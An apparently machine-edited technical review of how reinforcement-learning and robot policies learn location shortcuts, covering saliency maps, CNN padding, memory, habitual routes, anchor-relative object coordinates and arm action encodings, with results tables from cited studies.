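An on-screen timer can also reveal where the agent is. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where reward comes from moving through the level. The game runs the same way every time, so once an agent plays consistently, the timer shows how far through the level it is. The agent can then learn which button to press at which time instead of looking at the obstacles.

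Song and colleagues noticed this in saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect the policy's output. The maps highlighted the timer and parts of the background, such as clouds, which move backwards as the character advances. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the reward at which they had stopped training the ordinary agents. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Rewards typically varied by about 40 points between runs.

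*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) tested whether saliency maps can detect this kind of cue. It trained agents to imitate an expert from Atari frames with a few added pixels that encoded the expert's most likely action. For a control group, the added pixels were random. In all three games, the maps clearly distinguished the agents with useful hints from the controls. This is good evidence that saliency maps can detect a cue whose location researchers already know, but they are less reliable for finding an unknown one. For example, the Pong agents' maps highlighted the ball although the agents depended on the opponent's paddle. A more direct test is to change only the number on the screen, not the game itself, and see whether the agent acts differently.

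Covering the score panel closes the leak only if the program does it before recentring the picture. The panel has a fixed place on the screen, so if it is still there during recentring, it moves by the opposite of the avatar's position, and its new place reveals the agent's exact location. If the task needs a number from the panel, such as the diamond count missing from Boulderdash, the designer can pass that number to the policy separately.

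### The edges of the picture

Recentring adds empty strips beside the room, and their width reveals the agent's column, just as visible walls would. When the agent is in column 2 of the 7 by 7 room, for example, the 13 by 13 canvas has five empty columns on the left and one on the right. Cropping hides the strips whenever the agent is far enough from a wall. Otherwise, the designer can vary the size of the room and the target's place in it, so that the strips no longer predict where the target is.

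A convolutional network can pick up location from a raw picture because of how it handles the image border. It slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights everywhere, so moving an object should only move the network's response. At the border, however, a filter extends past the edge, and most networks fill in the missing pixels with zeros, which is called zero padding. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) explains how this padding reveals location.

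A filter three pixels wide can copy each pixel one place to the left. A bright pixel at the left edge then moves out of the picture, while one anywhere else stays in it. If the network then takes the maximum over the whole picture, it outputs 0 when the bright pixel started at the left edge and 1 when it started anywhere else. In one experiment, a single layer with one 5 by 5 filter could perfectly distinguish a patch at the top left from the same patch at the bottom right.

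In deeper networks, the effect reaches further inwards with every layer. ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, could still distinguish the two places with a 128-pixel border around them. That is wider than the distance from any pixel in a standard 224-pixel photograph to its nearest edge, which is at most 112 pixels.

Kayhan and van Gemert then built a small test for location shortcuts. The network had to classify images by whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, the blocks always appeared near the top of a black image for one class and near the bottom for the other. A second test set swapped the two heights.

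| Border handling | Accuracy, heights as in training | Accuracy, heights exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding, which wraps the picture around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution adds enough zeros for every filter weight to pass over every pixel. The three-pixel filter needs two zeros on each side instead of one, and the copied pixel lands in the margin instead of disappearing. Full convolution made a ResNet-50 about 15% slower to train. Wrapping the picture needs no extra computation, but it puts content from one side next to content from the other, and accuracy fell.

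In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested whether trained networks contain position information. They froze a network's weights and trained a small decoder to predict how far across the image each pixel was, using only the network's internal values. For VGG16, another common image network, the decoder's output had a correlation of 0.74 with the true positions. This fell to 0.38 when they removed the padding. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, had already reported this effect. A decoder that received only the image scored about zero. Later layers contained more position information than early ones.

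Islam and colleagues find that removing the padding leaves the least position information, but Kayhan and van Gemert's unpadded network relied on location completely. The two groups measured different things. Islam and colleagues' decoder measures how much position information can easily be read from a network trained to recognise objects. Kayhan and van Gemert's red and green blocks test what a network learns when location predicts the answer, which is the situation facing a designer worried about a location shortcut.

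Islam and colleagues also find that wider padding, of the kind full convolution uses, makes position easier to decode, probably because the extra zeros form a visible frame around a photograph. Kayhan and van Gemert's blocks were on black, so the extra zeros only extended the background. The fill colour also matters. When Islam and colleagues pasted small images onto larger canvases, their unpadded networks classified 82.2% of them correctly on a black canvas but 66.4% on a white one of the same size. They conclude that black gives a network more information about location, so the black fill around a recentred picture is not neutral.

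For many policies, changing the padding would not help. Full convolution removes location information only if the network then pools over the whole picture, for example by taking a maximum. The networks of Ye and colleagues and of Hill and colleagues instead feed the image features into layers with a separate weight for each place in the picture, so these layers can use location however the border is padded.

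In a recentred picture, each position represents a displacement from the agent, which the policy needs anyway. The padding leak therefore matters mainly when the view stays fixed to the room, as with many robot cameras, and the designer relies on convolution to make the policy's behaviour independent of location. Swapping the locations of two kinds of scene, as in the block test, shows whether the policy uses the leak.

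### Memory of past steps

A policy with memory can work out its position from its own movements, even if the picture doesn't show it. For example, if every episode starts at (1, 1), an agent that has moved three steps right and two up is at (4, 3).

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested how navigation without a camera depends on memory. Their agents had to reach a given point in a simulated house. The only sensor measured how far the agent had moved and turned, and the system summed these readings into a position and heading relative to the start. In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. They almost never reached it when their memory contained only the current observation, and performance improved as the memory lengthened, up to about 1,000 steps.

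Wijmans and colleagues then trained separate networks to read the agents' memories. One could estimate where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received a memory from another episode. Another could roughly map the open floor near the agent's path. The agents had no collision sensor, but a simple classifier could detect from the memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had led to a collision. An agent can therefore locate walls by bumping into them, even if its input never shows them.

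The successful agents trained in many houses, with position measured from a new random start in each episode. Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents in a single house with coordinates fixed to the building. These agents memorised the shortest routes and succeeded in 100% of training episodes, but in 0% of episodes in a new house. The number of training houses also differed, so the coordinate frame may not account for the whole gap.

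To detect the leak, a designer can train a decoder on the memory, as Wijmans and colleagues did, or shorten the memory and see whether behaviour changes. Shortening the memory can lower performance even without a leak, because the task itself may need memory, as theirs did. A more specific test is to start the agent in an unusual place with the target at a familiar displacement. A policy that counts its steps from the usual start will then go to the wrong place.

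Each episode should start at a random place and heading, with the agent's memory cleared between episodes. The agent can then add up its past steps to get its distance from the start, but not its position in the room. It can still find out where it is by exploring, which many tasks require. For tasks that don't need memory, a policy without memory is safest.

### Habitual routes

An agent's own habits can make its location a proxy for other information. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In one of their tasks, a maze ends in two goals, and a green or purple signal at the start indicates the correct one. A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. It can then infer the signal from its location and doesn't need to remember it. When Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, the ice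 pushed the agent from one path to the other, and the agent could no longer choose the correct goal.

Here the agent creates the link between location and reward by always taking the same route, whereas the designer's levels created it in the corner-goal task on the 7 by 7 grid. This can happen even when the observation contains everything the agent needs. In another task, the agent's input included its row, but its usual route never left the top row. It learned to ignore the row and failed when an obstacle forced it into the bottom one.

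Suau and colleagues exposed the habit by forcing the agent off its route, using ice, an obstacle and a different starting cell. They repeated these tests throughout training. With PPO, performance off the usual route rose at first and then fell once the agent had settled on a route, so a designer who tests only an early version of the policy could miss the problem.

The remedies add variety to the agent's experience. DQN, a learning algorithm that trains on a store of past experience, still performed perfectly off its route when the store held 100,000 steps, but got worse when it held only the latest 10,000. With the smaller store, taking a random action 10% of the time prevented the decline. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones prevented the decline in the maze with the signal.

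Random actions did not help on a third task, Key2Door, in which the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. In training, the agent always started beside the key, so near the door it acted as if it had the key, and it failed when it started there without one. Random actions probably did not help because an agent that starts beside the key has almost always picked it up before it gets near the door. Starting some training episodes near the door would directly give the agent experience of being there without the key.

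*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) proposes a remedy in the learning rule. Some algorithms make an action more probable in proportion to its value, which is the total reward that follows it. Others use the advantage, which is the value minus the average value for the policy's current input. Suppose the policy's only input in Key2Door is the agent's location. Near the door, the agent has the key in 95% of cases, and going to the door is then worth 1. In the other 5%, it is worth 0, so the average is 0.95.

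With raw values, the common case reinforces "go to the door" with a weight of 1, and the rare case has a weight of 0, so it adds nothing to the update. With advantages, the common case has a weight of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and the rare case has a weight of 0 − 0.95 = −0.95. The single failure now has as much weight as 19 successes, which pushes the policy to take the key into account.

In three simple environments, Suau's agents failed off their usual routes when trained with raw values and coped when trained with advantages. But PPO normally uses advantages, and the PPO agents in *Bad Habits* still failed. Suau reports that the number of samples per update and the scaling of the advantages can change the outcome considerably, so the test is still needed whichever learning rule is used.

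### What cropping costs

Cropping removes information that the task may need. On the 7 by 7 grid, a 5 by 5 window around the agent contains the goal in 792 of the 2,352 placements, or about 34%. In the other placements, the policy has to search, and it will learn to search where the goal usually was during training. A direction shortcut can then return even if the policy reliably goes to any goal it can see, much as the CoinRun agent had to run right before a coin came into view. In Simple Zelda, recentred and cropped agents won 14.9% of test games.

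Ye and colleagues give the example of an enemy that grows stronger over time. The player should deal with it early, but a player with a cropped view may not know that it exists. Their own games rarely depend on such distant events, so their results are little evidence of how much cropping hurts performance in these cases. The harm does appear in Hill and colleagues' experiment, where the 5 by 5 window often left out the bed. Training success fell from 99% to 93%, and learning took longer.

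A designer should therefore begin with a recentred canvas that shows everything and crop it only if that improves results on new levels. The window has to contain whatever can change the next action. If one distant object matters, its displacement from the agent can go into the input as two numbers, like the compass in Procgen's Jumper. For distant events in general, Ye and colleagues suggest, but did not test, blurring the picture more with distance instead of cropping it. Memory of what the agent saw earlier can also make up for a small window, but it gives the policy another way to work out its absolute position.

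## Choosing the object from which positions are measured

When a policy receives a list of objects, subtracting one object's position from all the others has the same effect as recentring a picture. The designer has to choose which object to use as this anchor. In one of the games that Derstroff and colleagues tested, the best anchor gave about 30 times the score of the worst, although both made the policy unaffected by scene shifts.

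They call the resulting input ORCA (Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor). ORBiT (Object-Relative inductive-Bias Transformer) is the network they built to use it.

### From a list of objects to an action

Each object in the list has a type, a position p and a velocity v. In the Atari games, the velocity is the change in position since the previous step.

1. Pick an anchor, with position p_a, velocity v_a and heading φ. In Atari this is usually the player's character.
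2. Subtract the anchor's position and velocity from those of every object.
3. Rotate the results by −φ, so that the anchor always faces the same way in the input. Derstroff and colleagues skip this step in Atari and table football, where the anchor has no meaningful heading.
4. Pass the objects to the network.

For an object of type c, the new entry is

[c, R(−φ)(p − p_a), R(−φ)(v − v_a)].

The anchor stays in the list, with zeros for its position and velocity.

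ORBiT turns each entry into a vector of 128 numbers. Three transformer layers then use attention to update each object's vector with information from the others. The network averages the vectors into one, from which it computes the action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. The average does not depend on the order of the objects, and it works for any number of them.

Suppose positions in Asterix are written as (platform, distance along the platform). The player is first at (1, 0) with a cauldron at (1, 5), and later at (3, 4) with the cauldron at (3, 9). Every number in the world-frame input is different, but subtracting the player's position from the cauldron's gives (0, 5) both times, meaning that the cauldron is on the player's platform, five units to the right.

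The distance between any two objects is still in the input. For objects i and j, subtracting one entry from the other gives

R(−φ)(p_i − p_a) − R(−φ)(p_j − p_a) = R(−φ)(p_i − p_j).

Subtracting one object's position from another's cancels the anchor's position, and rotation doesn't change lengths. If a lyre is three units to the player's left, at (0, −3), and the cauldron is at (0, 5), then the cauldron is eight units to the right of the lyre. The network still has to learn to compute such differences when it needs them.

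The subtraction removes the anchor's position and velocity in the world. Derstroff and colleagues expect this to matter little in most of their games, because static objects in the list can serve as landmarks.

### What the theorem guarantees

Shifting or turning the whole scene leaves the anchor-relative list unchanged. Subtracting the anchor's position cancels the shift, which is also why an agent-centred policy passes a scene-shift test, and undoing the anchor's heading also undoes the turn. Derstroff and colleagues prove this for any choice of anchor and any number of dimensions. Their theorem also covers velocities, which turn with the scene but do not change when it shifts.

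The Atari and football experiments test only the part about shifts, since their anchors have no heading.

### Atari results game by game

To compare games with different scoring systems, Derstroff and colleagues use the human-normalised score,

(agent's score − random score) / |human score − random score|,

so that random play scores 0 and a human tester 1. They average with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results.

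They trained four agents, pairing each kind of coordinates with both the transformer and a simpler network that joins all the objects into one long input. A fifth agent learned from pixels. Each agent trained for 40 million frames with five random seeds. The last row below gives the published averages. The other rows give the mean score in each game, converted using the random and human scores listed in *Atari-5* (2022), a study of how few games a benchmark needs.

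| Game | Transformer, world frame | Transformer, anchor-relative | Simpler network, world frame | Simpler network, anchor-relative | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 1.28 | 25.72 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Boxing | −0.92 | 7.46 | 7.71 | 7.55 | 7.63 |
| Gopher | 1.21 | 3.59 | 1.09 | 3.04 | 0.41 |
| Tennis | 2.31 | 2.69 | 2.05 | 2.95 | 1.15 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
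| Breakout | 11.16 | 11.41 | 4.49 | 6.65 | 7.06 |
| Alien | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Space Invaders | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Amidar | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Freeway | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Frostbite | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pong | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Kangaroo | 1.64 | 1.16 | 1.44 | 1.24 | 2.06 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.54 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

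Most of the transformer's large gains come from Asterix, Boxing and Gopher. The interquartile mean limits the effect of a single extreme score, but Asterix still matters. Applying the same average to the game scores in the table gives a gain of about 0.73 with Asterix and 0.47 without it. (The published gain is 0.56, because Derstroff and colleagues did not average over each game first.)

ORBiT scores above 1 in seven games and at most 0.32 in five, so its average of 1.10 also doesn't mean that it plays most games at about human level. The pixel agent has a higher mean score than ORBiT in eight of the 13 games, though often by a small margin. Stronger agents score far higher than both. On Ms. Pac-Man, the agent in *Agent57* (2020), which had much more training, scored 63,994 points, compared with 2,449 for ORBiT.

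The comparison with the world-frame transformer probably overstates the frame's effect. In Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man, that transformer did worse than random play, while the simpler network did much better with the same world-frame coordinates. The transformer seems to have had a separate problem with this input, and all the agents used standard training settings without further tuning. The simpler network's gain of 0.15 is a more cautious estimate of the frame's effect.

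The anchor-relative transformer scored lower in two games, Kangaroo and Pong. The difference in Kangaroo comes from one world-frame training run that scored far above the others. Derstroff and colleagues suspect that Pong is harder without absolute position, but say they need more data to be sure.

### Scene shifts and altered games

With anchor-relative inputs, both networks that Derstroff and colleagues tested kept nearly all of their score after a coordinate offset, as the theorem predicts. Average losses were also small in the altered games from HackAtari, which the theorem does not cover, but individual results varied widely. In Freeway, when all the cars stopped, the world-frame transformer fell from 31 points to 8 and the simpler network from 31 to 0, while both anchor-relative agents stayed at 32. In Ms. Pac-Man, ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 points to 214 in a new maze, so an agent-centred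 frame did not help it cope with an unfamiliar layout.

Pong is harder to explain, because the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle is available in either frame. When the opponent was hidden, the world-frame agents fell from 18 points to about −20, but the anchor-relative agents' scores did not drop. These agents evidently didn't depend on the shortcut, and the experiment does not show why.

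Shuffling the list of objects tests a different kind of robustness. It did not affect either transformer, but the simpler network lost 85% to 93% of its score, whichever coordinates it used. This network has separate weights for each slot in the list, so moving an object to another slot changes which weights apply to it. A designer who uses such a network has to keep the order fixed.

### Table football with the ball as anchor

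Each player in table football controls eleven figures on four rods, so no single figure is an obvious reference point. Derstroff and colleagues measured positions from the ball. They trained agents in simulation by self-play for about 6.6 billion time steps, then played each of the five ORBiT agents against each of the five agents of every other type. Each match ran to 2,000 goals.

ORBiT conceded 73 goals out of 50,000 to the world-frame transformer, which had the same architecture and received the same objects, and 330 to a simpler network that received the ball's position and the joint readings. The world-frame transformer was a weak opponent, since it scored only 3,895 of 50,000 goals against the simpler network. The 73 goals are therefore good evidence that this transformer learned poorly from world coordinates, but they overstate ORBiT's advantage over a reasonable alternative.

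The list of objects includes the two goals, which never move, so ORBiT can still work out where the ball is on the table. Its advantage therefore can't come from hiding absolute position. More likely, the network learned faster because the input directly included each figure's displacement from the ball.

### Four anchors in the same game

Derstroff and colleagues built a game called Tag to measure the effect of anchor choice, since they had not tried other anchors in table football. The player chases a moving target around a 10-by-10-unit arena. Five distractors move like the target and differ from it only in type, and two landmarks stay still. The player catches the target by coming within one unit of it. The target and the distractors then reappear at random places more than three units from the player.

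The player controls its speed and steering, so its heading matters, and the input needs the full rotation. The velocities also need correcting, because everything appears to move sideways when the player turns. If the player stands still and turns left by 22.5 degrees in one step, a landmark four units ahead appears to move right at about 1.6 units per step.

The table shows the number of catches in 500 steps, as an interquartile mean over five training runs.

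| Anchor | Transformer | Simpler network | Same input after a scene shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 | yes |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 | yes |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 | yes |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 | yes |
| None (world frame) | 1.8 | 5.6 | no |

The landmark passes the scene-shift test because the test moves it along with everything else. During an ordinary game the landmark never moves, so subtracting its position only subtracts a constant from every position, and the policy faces the same learning problem as in the world frame.

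On the 7 by 7 grid, the 2,352 placements of agent and goal produce 2,352 distinct inputs when positions are measured from a fixed landmark. Using the agent as the anchor reduces these to 168, so the policy can reuse what it learns in one place everywhere else. Robustness to a scene shift and reuse of experience are therefore separate benefits, and a designer who measures only robustness could choose an anchor that makes learning no easier.

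A distractor's movement has nothing to do with the task. Suppose the grid contains an agent, a goal and a distractor. There are 15,624 possible arrangements of their relative positions, whichever of the three is the anchor. If the agent is the anchor, the goal's entry alone determines the right move. If the distractor is the anchor, the policy has to subtract the agent's entry from the goal's, and both entries change whenever the distractor moves. In Tag, the distractor's turns also rotate the whole input. The input still contains all the information, as the formula for distances guarantees, but the network has to extract it from numbers that change for reasons unrelated to the task.

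The target works as an anchor because the player's position relative to the target contains the displacement the policy needs. But the player steers relative to its own heading, so the policy has to convert between the two frames. The transformer performed almost as well as it did with the player as the anchor. The simpler network's results varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 14.7 catches.

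With the player as anchor, ORBiT also caught about as many targets when the test had zero or ten distractors instead of five. Removing both landmarks lowered its catches only from 22.4 to 21.9, so it did not need them to locate itself in the arena.

None of this tests for a direction shortcut. The target reappeared in all directions during training, so a rule like "go up and right" would have failed then too.

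### When the anchor is uncertain or one is not enough

Derstroff and colleagues chose each anchor by hand and assumed perfect object detection. In Atari, they read the objects' positions from the game's memory. A robot has to estimate them. Errors in the anchor's position are worse than errors in other objects' positions because they affect the whole list. If the estimate is 2 cm too far left, every other object appears 2 cm too far right. The effect of a heading error grows with distance, so an error of 5 degrees moves an object 60 cm away by about 5 cm. If the anchor disappears from view, the program cannot compute any of the entries.

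Their experiments are also limited to two dimensions. *Frame Mining* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) had already compared anchors in three dimensions, using simulated robots that learned from point clouds, which are sets of measured points on the surfaces in a scene. On tasks such as opening cabinets and moving a bucket, coordinates centred on the robot's hand or on the target part often worked better than those centred on a fixed point in the world.

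The best frame depended on the task, and two-armed robots needed more than one. Liu and colleagues combined frames by giving each its own network, which produced a complete action. Another network then set each action's weight for each joint. The table shows success rates for reinforcement learning. For the two-armed tasks, "hand" means the right hand, and the combination uses the base and both hands.

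| Task | Robot's base | Hand | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a cabinet door | 54% | 80% | 84% |
| Open a drawer | 88% | 93% | 93% |
| Push a chair with two arms | 7% | 2% | 36% |
| Move a bucket with two arms | 23% | 19% | 81% |

The base frame received more weight while the robot drove towards the bucket, and the hand frames gained weight once the hands were handling it. Combining frames also helped in imitation learning, but by less, because the single-frame policies already moved the bucket in 76% and 80% of attempts. The combined policy reached 91%. Adding the target part as a further frame raised success on the chair task from 36% to 53%, although Liu and colleagues used the part's exact position from the simulator.

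Demonstrations can help to choose the anchor automatically. *One Hand Watches The Other* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, describes a score based on how closely the demonstrations agree in each frame. At time t, let Σ_t^(f) be the covariance matrix of the demonstrated poses in frame f, which measures how much they vary. The score is

ω(f) = max over t of det(Σ_t^(f))⁻¹ / Σ_c det(Σ_t^(c))⁻¹,

where the sum runs over all candidate frames c. In one dimension, if the hand's position has a variance of 1 cm² relative to a cup and 9 cm² relative to a plate, the cup scores 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9 and the plate 0.1. Taking the maximum over time keeps a frame that matters only briefly, such as when the hand closes on the cup.

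This score has the same weakness as learning from those demonstrations directly. If the cup and the plate never move relative to each other, the hand's position varies equally in both frames and the two objects score the same. The relative positions of the cup and plate have to vary across the demonstrations before the score can be used to tell which object the task is about.

An anchor can be a recorded pose rather than an object. The method in *One Hand Watches The Other* also records the hand's pose at the start of each skill and uses it as a fixed frame, so the robot can return an object to its original place. But an object-centred frame doesn't account for the robot's own limits. *MSG* (2025), which also models the hand's pose relative to objects, cites frequent violations of joint limits in earlier object-centred work.

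### Pointing the axes at the goal

Multi-agent learning used agent-centred frames before Derstroff and colleagues, who don't claim to have invented them. In *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016) trained simulated vehicles to reach their goals without colliding. They placed the origin at the vehicle and pointed the x-axis at its goal, reasoning that the best policy should not depend on where the origin is or which way the axes point.

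With these axes, the goal is always straight ahead and its position reduces to one number, the distance. This removes the direction shortcut as well as the location shortcut, since moving straight ahead leads to the goal wherever it is. But the programmer has to specify in advance which object is the goal. In CoinRun, that would have meant specifying that the goal was the coin and not the end of the level, which the agent failed to learn.

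Chen and colleagues did not compare their frame with a world frame. Their vehicles took more than 26% less time to reach their goals than those using an established method, but this result covers the whole system. (The established method is called ORCA too, for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, and has no connection with the coordinates.)

### Graphs over all pairs of objects

A designer can avoid choosing an anchor by describing the relation between every pair of objects. In a relational graph, each object is a node and each relation is a labelled edge, such as "left of" or "next to". A neural network updates each node using information from its neighbours, with separate weights for each type of relation.

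*Grid-to-Graph* (Jiang, Minervini and colleagues, 2021) represents grid games as graphs with one node per cell. An edge from cell a to cell b gets the label "right" if x_a > x_b and "aligned" if the cells share a row or column. Other labels cover the remaining directions and the eight neighbouring cells. The rules use coordinates only to assign labels, so the network doesn't receive absolute positions. The label "right" is the same whether the cells are three or six columns apart, so a single edge contains less information than a displacement.

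They trained agents to cross a room with two rivers of lava and tested them with three. An ordinary convolutional network's return fell by 17.5%, from 0.958 to 0.790, while the graph network's fell by 1.7%, to 0.942. The graph network therefore generalised better to new obstacles. In the standard version of this game, the goal is always in the same corner, so the result doesn't show whether the graph network also generalises better to new goal locations.

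The two networks differed in more than their use of absolute position, because the graph also passes information directly between distant cells. Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the graph to see which mattered. On five small Atari-like games, the relations between neighbouring cells helped in almost all cases, and the long-distance and alignment relations helped in three of the games.

A graph can speed up learning even when the final policy doesn't use it. *Embracing Relational Reasoning in Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Utke, Houssineau and Montana, 2024) puts a similar graph into the critic, which estimates future reward during training. In one task, eight agents had to cooperate to collect a fruit on a 15 by 15 grid. After a million steps, the paper's method scored 0.98, while four standard methods scored 0.03 or less. Three of the four eventually reached 0.86 to 0.96, so the graph mainly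 saved training time. These averages come from only three training runs. Each agent's policy remained an ordinary network without the graph's invariance, so it could still depend on absolute position.

Derstroff and colleagues argue that anchor-relative coordinates offer the same invariance to shifts as a graph with less work. Tag has nine objects, so the list has nine entries, while a graph has 72 directed pairs and the designer must also decide what each edge should contain. The shorter input saves computation in the simpler network. It saves less in ORBiT, because attention also compares every pair of objects and its computation grows in the same way.

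They did not compare a graph with ORBiT, so the choice between the two depends on whether the task has a suitable anchor. If one object is always present and its relations to the others determine the action, subtracting its position is the simpler option to try first. A graph is more attractive if the important object changes during the task or can disappear.

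## Robot arms: absolute and relative states and actions

The designer of a robot arm's policy chooses one frame for the readings that the policy receives and another, which may be the same, for the movements that it outputs. Camera placement is also a choice of frame, because a camera fixed to the room shows where the gripper is, while a camera on the wrist moves with it. Any of these three choices can let the policy learn a location shortcut.

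### What an arm policy receives and outputs

*Visible Touch* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the policy receives pictures from a camera overlooking the scene and another on the wrist, plus eight numbers. Three numbers give the gripper's position, three give its orientation, and the last two both indicate whether it is grasping something. Position and orientation together are called the pose. Readings of the robot's own body, such as the gripper's pose or the joint angles, make up its proprioceptive state.

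The policy outputs seven numbers for each step: three for a displacement Δx, three for a rotation ΔR, and one to open or close the gripper. If x is the gripper's position and R its orientation, the next pose is

x′ = x + Δx, R′ = ΔR R.

The displacement is measured from the gripper along fixed world axes, so this output is agent-centred. A heading-aligned output would instead use x′ = x + R Δx and R′ = R ΔR.

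The policy in *Visible Touch* outputs actions in batches of ten steps, called action chunks, each covering one second of movement. Suppose the gripper began the episode 100 cm above the floor, is now at 95 cm, and should descend to 93, 91 and 89 cm over the next three steps. The table shows these heights in each encoding, before and after the physical table, the object and the gripper (including its starting height) are all raised by 10 cm.

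| Encoding | Original scene | Everything 10 cm higher |
|---|---|---|
| Input: absolute height | 95 | 105 |
| Input: height relative to the start of the episode | −5 | −5 |
| Output: absolute targets | 93, 91, 89 | 103, 101, 99 |
| Output: change since the start of the chunk | −2, −4, −6 | −2, −4, −6 |
| Output: change since the previous step | −2, −2, −2 | −2, −2, −2 |

The designer can also omit all or part of the pose from the input. *PALM* (2026) keeps the gripper's height, drops its two horizontal coordinates, and measures its rotation in the camera's frame.

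The last two rows of the table, step-by-step changes and changes measured from the start of the chunk, differ in how errors spread. If the first number is 1 cm too low, step-by-step changes leave every later position in the chunk 1 cm too low as well, whereas changes measured from the start of the chunk are wrong only at the first step. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that step-by-step changes can amplify the total error in a chunk of k steps by a factor of about (2k + 1)/π, which is about 39 for 60 steps. On a real arm, measuring from the start of the chunk scored about 10% higher on average than step-by-step changes.

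Relative outputs also make it easier to combine data from different sources. *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train one robot on demonstrations from operators controlling it and from people wearing matching grippers on their hands.

### Why joint changes depend on posture

A policy can also output changes in the joint angles. These are relative numbers too, but the same change moves the gripper differently in different postures. Take an arm that moves in a vertical plane, with two links of lengths l₁ and l₂, a shoulder angle θ₁ and an elbow angle θ₂. Measured from the shoulder, the gripper is at

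p(θ) = (l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂), l₁ sin θ₁ + l₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)).

If p(θ) is the gripper's position at joint angles θ, a joint change Δθ moves the gripper by Δp = p(θ + Δθ) − p(θ), which depends on θ as well as Δθ. If only the shoulder turns, by a small angle δ in radians, a gripper at (x, y) relative to the shoulder moves by about δ(−y, x).

Suppose the gripper is 40 cm in front of the shoulder and 20 cm below it. Turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, moves the gripper 2 cm forward and 4 cm up. If the table is 10 cm higher, the gripper is at the same place above the table when it is 10 cm below the shoulder, and the same turn moves it 1 cm forward and 4 cm up. A wrist camera would show the same picture in both cases, so a policy that relied on that picture would output the same joint change and not move the gripper far enough forward.

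When a policy outputs a gripper displacement, a conventional controller calculates the joint changes from the arm's actual posture. The controller therefore needs accurate joint readings, but the policy doesn't have to receive them. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the policy's and the controller's use of state readings separately on simulated arms. Fully corrupting the pose given to OpenVLA-OFT left its success rate on one suite at 97.0%. Errors of about 2 cm in the controller's reading lowered success from 96% to 47%.

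### A policy that worked at one table height

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, showed that a policy can depend too heavily on its pose reading. They fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a pen holder, using about 300 demonstrations at a table height of 80 cm. The policy output gripper displacements. They then changed the table height and ran 30 trials under each condition.

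| Wrist cameras | Pose input | Table at 72 cm | Table at 80 cm (training) | Table at 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, normal view | Absolute | 0/30 | 30/30 | 0/30 |
| One, normal view | Absolute, shifted by hand to match the table | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| One, normal view | Absolute, with random errors of up to 5 cm in height during training | 24/30 | 30/30 | 11/30 |
| One, normal view | None | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
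| Two, wide view | None | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

The second row is the most informative. With the table at 90 cm, subtracting 10 cm from the height reading gives the policy the values it was trained on. This offset repairs the behaviour, the reverse of its effect in the coordinate offset test. The pictures and the physical task were the same as in the first row, so the height reading alone caused the failures.

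Random errors in the reading during training made it a less reliable cue, but the errors reached only 5 cm, and the two test heights differed from the training height by 8 and 10 cm. Collecting 30 demonstrations at each of ten heights from 75 to 84 cm, a range that still excluded both test heights, raised success at those heights only to 11.7%, even with the wide-view cameras.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on other tasks. Removing pose input raised average success at new heights from 0% to 85% over three pick-and-place tasks. For horizontal moves, it raised the average from 6% to 64% over five tasks, the same three plus folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator. With pose input, the shirt and bottle policies succeeded in 18.3% and 11.7% of trials. Those two results account for the whole 6% average, so the three pick-and-place policies must have scored close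 to zero. In the shirt test, the researchers moved one or both arms sideways by 15 cm instead of moving the shirt.

Testing only on the standard LIBERO tasks would have missed the effect of pose input, because π0 succeeded 93.8% of the time with it and 94.5% without it.

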